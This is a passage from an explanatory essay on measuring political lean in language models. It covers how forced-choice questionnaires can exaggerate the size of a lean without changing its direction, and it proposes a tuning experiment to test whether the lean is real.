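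Such a style can hide a real tendency. Suppose a model gives a balanced answer 90% of the time when allowed to, and takes the left-wing side in 80% of the remaining cases. Its open answers are then 90% balanced, 8% left-wing and 2% right-wing. If a test forces it to pick a side, and it does so in the same proportions, its answers are 80% left-wing and 20% right-wing. The forced choice widens the gap from 6 to 60 percentage points, but the model's tendency to favour the left, which determines the gap's direction, hasn't changed.

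The evidence fits a combination of this kind better than either extreme. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass by arguing that different questionnaires give results in the same direction. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) criticises the methods behind many of the results but accepts that the lean is real. Forced-choice tests could agree because they share a flaw, but many models also lean left after researchers change the order of the options, balance the statements or let the models write freely. The referendum votes and the effect of a stated identity show that the lean doesn't extend to every setting.

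The persistence argument adds little to this evidence. The paired responses that Bhatia and colleagues examined usually took similar political stances, so training on such data would do little to remove a real lean. Developers may have better private data, but if that data rewards balanced explanations in conversation, it may not cover a questionnaire that doesn't allow such explanations.

Training a model directly against the lean would be a stronger test. Researchers could tune it on pairs of political essays in which the chosen essay is balanced and the rejected one leans left in half the pairs and right in the other half. They would then measure the lean in new essays and on forced-choice questions. If it fell in both, a shared tendency would be the likely cause. If it fell only in the essays, the questionnaire score could be an artefact of the test, or the correction might have failed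 to spread, as sometimes happens between refusals in text and tool calls. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could add forced-choice pairs on half of the topics, with the options in varied orders, and test the model on the other half.
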